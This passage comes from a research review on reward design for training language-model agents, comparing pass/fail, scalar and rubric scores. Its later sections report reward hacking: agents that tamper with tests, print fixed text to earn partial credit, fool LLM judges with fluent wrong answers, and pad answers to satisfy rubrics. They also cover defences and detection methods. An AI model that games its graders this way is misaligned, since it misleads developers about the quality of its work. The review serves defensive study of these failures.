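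Grouping helps because meeting one criterion adds little reward unless the run is likely to meet the rest of its group. Suppose an agent refunds the right amount 90% of the time but verifies the customer only 20% of the time, and the two are independent. The table shows how much the average reward rises if the agent improves on either one by 10 percentage points.

| Improvement | Weighted sum | Identity and amount grouped |
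|---|---|---|
| Right amount more often | 3/9 × 0.1 = 0.033 | 6/9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.013 |
| Identity check more often | 3/9 × 0.1 = 0.033 | 6/9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.060 |

The sum gives equal credit for either improvement. The group gives over four times as much credit for the identity check, which the agent usually gets wrong.

On medical questions, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost to the weighted sum (32%). The holistic mark and ProRubric each recovered 38%, so rewriting the rubric had no measurable advantage over showing it to a judge and asking for one mark. Rewriting did help in science, where ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the holistic mark and the unrewritten groups each recovered at most 3.2.

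Changes that kept the sum didn't help. Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1. Changing the weights instead gave an appropriateness of 25.3. A penalty for moving too far from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much.

Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The groups' scores are still added together, so the model is rewarded for putting more material in its answers, which grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800. The paper presents this as a trade-off, since the untrained model's cautious answers covered much less.

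But one comparison in the same paper weakens that defence. A copy of the model trained to imitate example answers from the dataset reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. A developer who cared only about these conversations would therefore have done better without reinforcement learning, although the imitation-trained model did worse on MedQA, a medical exam (59.5% against 65.1%).

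The weighted sum caused a collapse in only some fields. Appropriateness, measured on criteria suited to each field, fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Both judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing.

Part of the explanation is how much the rubrics reward naming an item without discussing it. Doing so raised scores a lot in medicine, less in dialogue, and not detectably in science or writing. The paper does not explain why writing improved. On ResearchQA, where a good answer has to cover a topic broadly, the plain sum even scored slightly higher than ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

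Language models, not doctors, gave all these scores, and they didn't always agree. Of the two judges without a rubric in science, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and the other in 1%. The medical result is better supported because both judges and the physicians' criteria support the same conclusion.

### Scaling each criterion before adding

GRPO loses more information when it turns the total into an advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two runs and two yes/no criteria. In one group, the first run meets neither criterion and the second meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the first run again meets neither but the second meets both, so the totals are (0, 2). Because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, both groups get advantages of −1 and +1, and the run that met both criteria gets no more credit than the run that met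 one.

Their method, GDPO, calculates an advantage for each criterion separately and then adds them. The totals (0, 1) now give advantages of −1 and +1, and (0, 2) gives −2 and +2. (Liu and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation and report 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2.) A final step rescales the advantages over the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable as the number of criteria grows.

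GDPO can also distinguish between runs with equal totals. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO cannot, because it uses only the total. The paper also applies GDPO to continuous scores for image captions. The table shows the effect on a group of four refund runs, using weights of 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1, before the final rescaling.

| Run | Weighted sum | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
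|---|---|---|---|
| A: no identity check | 0.67 | −0.96 | −3.04 |
| B: check and refund only | 0.67 | −0.96 | −2.73 |
| C: no case log | 0.89 | +0.58 | +1.89 |
| Everything right | 1.00 | +1.35 | +3.89 |

Here GDPO penalises the skipped identity check slightly more than B's three minor failures, but this depends on the other runs in the group. If C also skips the identity check but logs the case, so that half the runs make A's mistake, A's advantage becomes −1.27 and B's becomes −2.20. GDPO penalises a failure more when fewer runs share it, regardless of how serious it is.

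In a test of tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an average accuracy of 32.8% when trained with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. These figures are averages over five training runs. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation was left out, as in Dr. GRPO, the model never learned the format.

Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length limit was much easier to meet, so the model learned to meet it first, which hurt accuracy. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 points. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better.

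| Training | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making one reward depend on the other is a small version of a gate. With GDPO, it turned a loss of accuracy into a gain while keeping nearly nine in ten answers within the limit. For the refund task, this suggests rewarding politeness only when the agent has verified the customer, instead of looking for the right weight for it.

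### Should near misses earn anything?

An all-or-nothing reward doesn't let success on one criterion compensate for failure on another. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared it with fractional credit when training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Each request had a rubric, with about six to ten criteria on average. The first reward gave credit only when an answer met every criterion, the second was the fraction of criteria met, and the third averaged the two. The table shows the percentage of test answers that met every criterion.

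| Training reward | Single complex requests | Long conversations | Standing instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper prints an average of 55.7 for the mixed reward, but that doesn't match its three category scores, so it isn't clear whether the mixture beat the plain fraction.)

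The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but the test counted only perfect answers, which favoured it. The fractional reward scored 8 points higher on long conversations but left the model worse than before on single requests. Because the results are so uneven and He and colleagues call the study preliminary, the average is weak evidence that all-or-nothing rewards are better in general.

He et al. suggest that fractional rewards may be noisier because the judge makes mistakes on individual criteria. But the same mistakes can distort a strict reward more. If a judge is right about each of eight criteria 95% of the time, a perfect answer gets an average fractional reward of 0.95 but gets the all-or-nothing reward only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. Strict rewards are safer when programs do the checking. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training language models, uses an all-or-nothing reward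 for requests with several constraints, and a Python function checks each constraint in 14,000 of its training prompts.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason for strictness. It shows mathematically that partial credit can trap a model on half-right answers. In a simplified version of training, the push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose a model gives half-right answers 50% of the time, fully right answers 1% of the time and wrong answers the other 49%.

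| | Half-right answers earn 0.5 | Half-right answers earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Push towards half-right answers | 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.120 | 0.50 × −0.01 = −0.005 |
| Push towards right answers | 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.007 | 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.010 |

With partial credit, training pushes the model towards half-right answers about 16 times as strongly as towards right ones. Once nearly all its answers are half right, they earn the same reward, so the model has little left to learn from.

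Shang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B to meet two constraints at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some other cases where one constraint began much easier, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a developer can't choose between the two rewards from the starting success rates alone.

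The calculation also assumes that training takes every possible answer into account. Real training uses only a few runs at a time, and a strict reward provides nothing to learn from if all of them fail. This problem gets worse as a rubric gets longer. The next table assumes that an agent meets each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others.

| Criteria | Runs that meet all of them | Groups of eight with no such run |
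|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 30 | 4% | 71% |

If a run must meet every criterion to earn a reward, a run that meets 29 of 30 earns the same as one that meets none. The single-group version of ProRubric had this problem, since all runs earned the same reward in about two-thirds of its training groups. This version matched the full method on appropriateness but covered less.

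Two other methods try to keep the strict standard while still making use of near misses. One of them, *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), takes a failed answer and deletes the constraints it broke from the request, so that the answer is correct for an easier request. This works well when a request has optional extras, but deleting the identity check and rewarding the agent for the rest would be a mistake.

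*ScopeIF* (2026) gives limited partial credit. An answer that fully meets m of n constraints scores at least m/n but less than (m + 1)/n. With five constraints, an answer that meets three and almost meets the other two scores between 0.6 and 0.8, while one that meets four scores at least 0.8. Partial credit can therefore separate answers that fully meet the same number of constraints, but it can't outweigh a fully met constraint. However, all constraints count equally, so an agent that skips the identity check can still make up for it with the log.

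### Ranking runs without a total

Comparing runs by dominance requires no weights and never favors a run that is worse on an important criterion. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) trains agents this way, ranking the runs in each group by dominance and converting the ranks into advantages. Developers can still state priorities, which slightly boost runs that do better on the more important criteria.

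The drawback is that many pairs of runs can't be compared. Suppose each of two runs has an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion. The chance that one dominates the other is 2 × (0.75ᵏ − 0.5ᵏ) for k criteria, which is 41% for 5 criteria, 11% for 10 and 0.6% for 20. More pairs are comparable when criteria tend to be met or missed together, but a long rubric with varied criteria leaves few comparable pairs.

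*GPDPO* (2026) trains only on pairs where one response dominates the other. It also tested a stricter version, in which the better response had to score strictly higher on every reward. This left fewer pairs and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, to 63.5%. Ranking the responses by a combined total instead also lowered accuracy, even though a total can rank almost every pair.

Testers who compare agents have a similar problem, because an agent that is truly better on all five criteria can still score lower on one by chance. If it has a 90% chance of coming out ahead on each, and the results are independent, it will lead on all five only 59% of the time. A tester should therefore allow for the margin of error on each criterion before concluding that neither agent dominates. If one agent really is better at identity checks and the other at explanations, choosing between them requires a judgement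 about which matters more to the shop.

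## Which scores are easiest to game?

Agents can game all three formats. How easily they do so seems to depend less on the format than on how well the grader applies the standard and how much the standard leaves out. A pass/fail score backed by thorough tests leaves few ways to earn credit without doing the task, but an agent that can interfere with the tests can get full marks. A judge's scalar score can keep rising while the work gets worse. A rubric tends to reward answers for covering more, even when they become longer and less accurate. Any ranking of the three formats is a guess, because no known study has compared them all under equal optimisation pressure.

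### A fooled grader or an incomplete standard

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of reward hacking. The first is a grader that misapplies the standard. In the refund task, a judge might credit the identity check because the agent wrote "thanks for confirming your details", although it never asked for any. The second is a gap in the standard itself. If the agent invents a delivery date and no item covers invented facts, even a perfect judge will give it full marks.

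A stronger grader using the same rubric can reveal the first problem but not the second, because the rubric itself is incomplete. Revealing the second problem requires a grader who judges the run without the rubric.

Both problems matter more in training than in measurement. If a judge wrongly passes one failed run in 50, a benchmark score rises by two points at most. But suppose GRPO trains on a group of eight failed runs and the judge wrongly passes one. That run gets the same advantage as a real success would, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever fooled the judge.

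### Passing tests without solving the task

Flattery and extra length don't raise a score when a program checks the code. Agents can still pass the tests without solving the problem, either by interfering with the testing software or by writing code that handles only the cases they expect the tests to cover.

The first kind is easy to recognise once someone looks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used an automatic rule to label submissions that had interfered with the tests. The researchers read 400 of the labelled submissions, and all were reward hacks. By the statistical rule of three, probably at most about 3/400 = 0.75% of the labels are false alarms. The check doesn't show how many hacks the automatic rule missed.

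A stricter pass mark helps against code that handles only easy cases, but not against interference, as SWE-Lancer's replaceable tests showed. Some teams therefore reward only code that passes every test. Agentica and Together AI trained DeepCoder-14B this way on 24,000 programming problems. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, this was meant to stop the model from printing memorised answers to public tests or handling simple cases without solving the main problem. The Decoder's *DeepCoder 14B matches OpenAI's o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports that the team used the 15 hardest tests for problems that had many.

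The number of tests matters as much as the scoring rule. Suppose a wrong program has an independent 80% chance of passing each test. With 5 tests, it passes them all 33% of the time, but with 15, only 3.5% of the time. If the reward is the share of tests passed, it earns 0.8 on average however many tests there are. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* describes another model rewarded only for passing every test, with hundreds of tests per problem on average.

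DeepCoder, which was trained with a strict reward, scored 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. This shows that a strict reward can produce a strong coding model, but it doesn't show that partial credit would have done worse.

### When partial credit becomes the goal

*Agnostics* (2025) tested this question directly by training Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language it was initially weak in. The ordinary reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In two other training runs, programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2 instead of 0. The table shows the share of problems each model fully solved after training.

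| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All tests only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| Partial credit, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| Partial credit, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

During training, reward from partial credit grew faster than reward from full solutions. Some programs just printed fixed text without attempting the problem, which the model often described as a "draft".

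A program that prints something irrelevant can score higher than an honest attempt. The irrelevant program always scores 0.2, while an honest attempt that passes with probability p and crashes with probability q scores p + 0.2(1 − p − q) on average. The honest attempt therefore does better only if p is greater than q/4. The untrained model solved about 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, and at that rate honest attempts do worse whenever more than 44% of them crash.

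The evidence is stronger for Codeforces than for LiveCodeBench. Two repeats of the ordinary training scored 19.9% and 21.6% on LiveCodeBench, so the second partial-credit run was within the normal range. The drop on Codeforces is much larger, but it was measured on 105 problems against only one model with ordinary training. The experiment gave credit for running without an error, not for passing some of the tests. It is therefore evidence against rewarding a step that requires no progress on the problem, but only weak evidence about rewarding the share of tests passed.

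*SecureCodeRL* (2026) makes the opposite choice. Many of the model's failures there were crashes or programs with no output, so the reward rises in stages:

| What the program does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints any output | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

This gives a model that can barely write working programs something to learn from. But a program that prints one irrelevant word earns 0.6, three times the partial credit that caused problems in *Agnostics*. Only the remaining 0.4 depends on the task.

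A score is also easier to game when the agent controls the evidence of its own progress. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) gives partial credit when an agent's program prints markers showing that it has reached stages such as loading the data and training a model. A separate copy of the language model adds the code that prints the markers, because an agent that wrote its own could print them all without doing the work. A failed program starts at −10 and gains only 0.1 per marker, so even one that reaches every stage scores far below a working solution.

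*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training models, favors graded rewards over binary ones as long as the measure equals the goal. Its example is the overlap between the box a model draws around an object and the correct box. A model can raise that score only by drawing a better box, so there is no easy first stage at which it can stop. Partial credit is dangerous when an agent can collect it without getting closer to success, as with the shaping bonuses described earlier.

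### Scalar scores that rise while quality falls

Much of the research on gaming scalar scores goes back to a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict how much people will like an answer and express this as a single number. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they optimised a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

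They described the curve with simple formulas. When the policy just picks the highest-scoring of several answers, the true gain is roughly

d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the choice has moved from the original model's behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and has vanished by d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at d = 2 and is back where it started at d = 4. A developer who sees only the small model's score has no sign of either point.

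Later work has found the same pattern in many settings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. Another survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that using several reward models together reduces over-optimisation but does not eliminate it.

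A model can quickly learn to exploit a flaw in the score it is trained on. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) added a bonus of half a standard deviation to a reward model's score whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". Within 100 training steps, nearly every answer contained it.

A score that rewards the look of good work can do a lot of damage. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions. As the reward climbed, the answers gained citations and legal jargon and grew by 86 words on average. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes.

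Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how the judge's strength affects this. Small models trained on school mathematics problems, and the reward was a judge's probability that the final answer was correct. The judge saw the solution but not the correct answer. The results below are for the smallest model after 150 steps, with three judges from the same family.

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct | Resistance lost |
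|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 97% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 82% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 37% |

The last column shows how much of its original ability to reject wrong answers each judge lost. The largest judge accepted 16% of wrong answers at first and 47% later, so it lost (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 37% of that ability.

A typical wrong answer had fluent, correct steps and a mistake in the last sum. Size alone didn't protect a judge, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families lost between 37% and 85% of their resistance.

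The smallest model's accuracy stayed flat when the largest judge scored its answers, but that doesn't prove hacking, because rewarding the model for correct answers didn't detectably raise its accuracy either. For a model three times as large, rewards for correct answers raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while rewards from the best judge left accuracy unchanged at 61%.

Fewer levels may make a scalar score harder to game. *Echo-N1* (2025) trained a model for empathetic conversation, using a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer is better than a reference answer. Converting that probability into a few discrete levels gave better results than using it directly, and delayed reward hacking. One likely reason is that a small rise in the probability, such as from 0.81 to 0.82, no longer increases the reward, so GRPO can't magnify the difference.

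### Rubrics that reward saying more

Rubrics spread the reward over many criteria. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every component added to shape a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. But fooling the judge about one of ten equally weighted criteria earns only a tenth of the reward, whereas fooling a pass/fail grader earns all of it.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on both sources of rubric hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric, a weighted list of yes/no criteria. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

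Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated what share of that credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the model's new credit was probably undeserved. That share was no lower for larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where it also began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

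Scores on HealthBench support this. With the weak judge, the model improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. (The paper puts the loss at a quarter of the gain, but its figures give about a fifth.) With the strong judge, it reached 0.316 by the end.

The judges made three kinds of mistake, in similar proportions:

- 36% of the wrong credits were for meeting part of a compound criterion, such as verifying the customer but not explaining why;
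- 35% were for something the answer only implied;
- 29% were for content on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. This suggests that a better judge makes fewer of the same errors, so clearer criteria might help both judges.

A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. The researchers asked the panel to compare answers from the original model and the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

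| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting may explain this. Items that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the weight, and items that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the model improved from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to meeting 42.5%, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

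An item such as "contains no incorrect statements" is also a weak deterrent because an answer can lose it only once. Suppose it is worth 4 points, and each extra claim has a 20% chance of being false and a 25% chance of earning another 4 points. The first extra claim gains 1 point on average and loses 0.8. Once a claim is false and the item is lost, each further claim still gains 1 point on average but risks nothing. Deducting points for each false claim would keep the deterrent in place.

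The reference for these results is a panel of models, not people. On separate answers graded by medical and science experts, the panel members matched the experts about as well as the strong judge did, with a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81 compared with 0.80. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, it therefore isn't clear that the panel is right, and some of the 15–21% may be deserved credit.

The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either. The panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long answer with several mistakes below a short, accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that training had produced.

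The effect was also smaller with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to errors and unwanted content. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 with the original rubrics. More balanced rubrics may do less harm, although the questions differed too. Each condition had only one training run, and the link between the rubrics' make-up and the decline is a correlation. In the medical experiment described earlier, a weighted sum similarly let easy items compensate for critical ones.

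### Has anyone compared all three formats?

No known study trains the same agent with binary, scalar and multi-dimensional scores under equal optimisation pressure and measures how much each version games its score. The closest experiments compare two options. *Agnostics* added one level to a pass/fail reward, and *Echo-N1* compared discrete and continuous versions of one score. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compared story-writing models trained on rubric scores with models trained on comparisons between pairs of stories. The rubric-trained model repeated itself more than the untrained one (13.6 against 11.5 on a repetition index), while the comparison-trained model repeated itself less (7.5). But the comparison training also changed the order in which the model encountered the criteria, so the format may not be the cause.

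Equal pressure is hard to arrange, because the same number of training steps can change agents by different amounts under different score formats. An agent that rarely succeeds would change less with pass/fail scores than with partial credit, and might seem harder to corrupt only because it had learned less. A fairer test would use the same grader for every format, compare the agents once they had moved equally far from the original model, and judge the results by a standard that none of the three rewards included.

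### How well do the defences work?

Stronger judges help most clearly. They cut the share of wrong credit by more than half in experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, and in Wang's experiments larger judges from the same family were harder to game. But in one comparison, a strong judge cost 20 times as much as the cheap model used in training.

A judge that scores well on a fixed test doesn't always train better models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two stories, then used them to train writers. Judges that reasoned first agreed more often with a large reference judge. But in seven of eight comparisons, the reference judge gave higher ratings to writers trained by judges that answered immediately. In one typical case, the writer trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and fell back to 501,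 while the other writer peaked at 961. The result is tentative because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The reference judge answered immediately too, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may achieve little. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to improve a judge. Four rounds changed the content of its rubric without any progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order of its output.

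**Dropping random criteria** during training makes any one trick for gaming the score less reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a new random subset of each rubric's criteria, roughly 30% or 50%, at every training step. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were comparable. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to test questions every 20 steps. The table shows the best score Sonnet gave an 8-billion-parameter model and the average over steps 400 to 600.

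| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 22 points without dropout. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a score of 67.5, about 10 points more than continuing with dropout. This suggests that stopping at the right time helps more than dropout, though the gap is a little overstated because the best of 30 checks is partly luck. Each condition had only one training run, and dropout made no difference in one of the tests on smaller models.

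Random removal works less well when criteria overlap. If three items reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar items together raises this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that it improved results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. A developer should also exempt some items from removal. If the identity check is missing from half the training steps, an agent that skips it loses no points in those steps.

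Programs can do part of the judge's work. In Yu and colleagues' method, a language model only extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number. A program then compares it with the correct value, which the language model is not shown. A judge handles the criteria that no program can check. The researchers tested the grader on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds, and counted how often it gave undeserved credit.

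| Type of bad answer | With program checks | Judge alone | Correct value visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

On ordinary answers, all three versions were about 95% accurate, so a normal accuracy test would not have shown the difference. The improvement is modest, and nearly a fifth of the answers written to fool the grader still fooled it. A language model does the extraction, so the grader can still be fooled even with a program check at the end.

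**Automated detection** means searching the training records for signs of hacking. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a judge so that they could tell when hacking began. The flawed judge added a bonus for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature, probably because training reinforced the two together.

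An AI agent then searched the records of those six runs without knowing about the flaws. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a theory about what had changed and narrowed down when the hacking began. Its best version detected all six cases. Its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because it was 82 steps late in one run. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. Since every run in this test contained hacking, the result doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also doesn't fix the hacking it detects.

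Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria during training. When the weak judge was used for training, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training judge's scores kept rising almost to the end.

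**A held-out holistic comparison** is the only one of these defences that directly targets what the rubric leaves out. A grader who has no rubric and plays no part in training compares the new agent's work with the old agent's. This is practical because it needs only an occasional sample of runs. It exposed the decline that the strong rubric judge had missed.

A held-out check can still fail if its grader rewards the same things as the training judge. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that judges' errors can carry over between model families. In the planted-flaw experiments, for example, a model that had learned to praise its own answers scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the flaw. Yet the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares whole answers, by 10.5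 to 8.5. For the refund agent, a safer held-out check would be to look up the payments in the database and have a person read a sample of the conversations.

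## What do evaluation builders recommend, and why do they disagree?

Published advice on scoring AI agents seems contradictory. Hamel Husain, a consultant on AI testing, recommends pass/fail, while Anthropic recommends partial credit. OpenAI recommends pass/fail for testing a model and a smooth score for training one. Much of the disagreement comes from using scores for different purposes. The rest is about whether graders can reliably make finer distinctions than pass/fail.

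### The case for pass/fail

Husain objects to scales from 1 to 5 in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), arguing that the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective and that people often pick the middle to avoid a hard decision. A pass/fail question makes them decide and saves time spent debating neighbouring marks. He also argues that scales need larger samples to detect a difference.

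A scale usually needs fewer runs than pass/fail if its extra levels reflect differences in quality, so the claim about samples isn't true in general. But it can be true if they don't. Suppose raters give successful runs a 4 or 5 at random, and failed runs a 1, 2 or 3 at random. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 65% one then takes about 1,880 runs of each agent using the average mark, compared with 1,470 using pass/fail.

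Husain suggests tracking gradual progress by splitting a quality into separate yes/no checks. For example, a grader checks an answer for five expected facts and reports that it contains four, rather than rating its accuracy from 1 to 5. The total is itself a scale with six levels, so he accepts numerical scores but objects to asking a grader to choose one directly.

Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring and testing AI applications, gives similar advice in *Writing good evaluators*. It warns against a "God Evaluator", a single judge that rates accuracy, tone and completeness together from 1 to 10, because its score doesn't show what to fix. Where a conversation can end in several ways, Langfuse suggests categorical labels such as "resolved", "abandoned" or "handed off", so that a sensible transfer to a human doesn't count as a failure.

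### The case for partial credit

Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. It suggests using a separate LLM judge for each dimension and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it doesn't have enough information. A developer can require the weighted total to reach a threshold, require every grader to pass, or combine the two rules.

This is closer to Husain's advice than it sounds, because both approaches could produce the same five yes/no marks for a refund run. Anthropic also tests whether a task is clear by whether two experts, working independently, should reach the same pass or fail verdict.

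An older Anthropic guide, *Create strong empirical evaluations*, conflicts with Husain more directly. It uses a yes/no question to check whether a reply reveals private health information, but 1-to-5 scales to rate empathy and how well a reply uses the earlier conversation. Its sample instructions describe only the two ends of each scale, so the judge has no description of what a 3 means.

### OpenAI's advice for testing and training

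OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends that LLM judges used in testing give a pass/fail grade or compare two answers, because these methods are more reliable. Human graders may use a numerical scale, but OpenAI advises showing them examples of different scores and adding a pass/fail threshold.

For training, OpenAI's *Graders* recommends against binary scores: "Produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp." A score that rises gradually as answers improve helps the training algorithm identify which changes matter. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* adds that training won't help a model that already gets the lowest or highest possible score.

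OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows why a developer might want a smoother score. The model o4-mini answered 100 medical questions, and only 16 answers matched the expected wording exactly, so the example grader gives 85% of the weight to how similar the wording is and 15% to an exact match.

| Model's answer | Expected answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| gallstone ileus | gall stone ileus | 0.82 |
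| hypopituitarism | pituitary adenoma | 0.48 |
| acute rheumatic fever | postinfectious glomerulonephritis | 0.22 |

The first answer is correct, but an exact-match test would give it 0 because of a space. The similarity score is smooth, but it can rise without the diagnosis being any better. The second answer gets almost half marks for naming a hormone deficiency when the right answer is a tumour, because the words look alike. The measure also ignores extra words, so a model could earn 0.85 by listing many diagnoses, as long as every word of the right one appeared somewhere.

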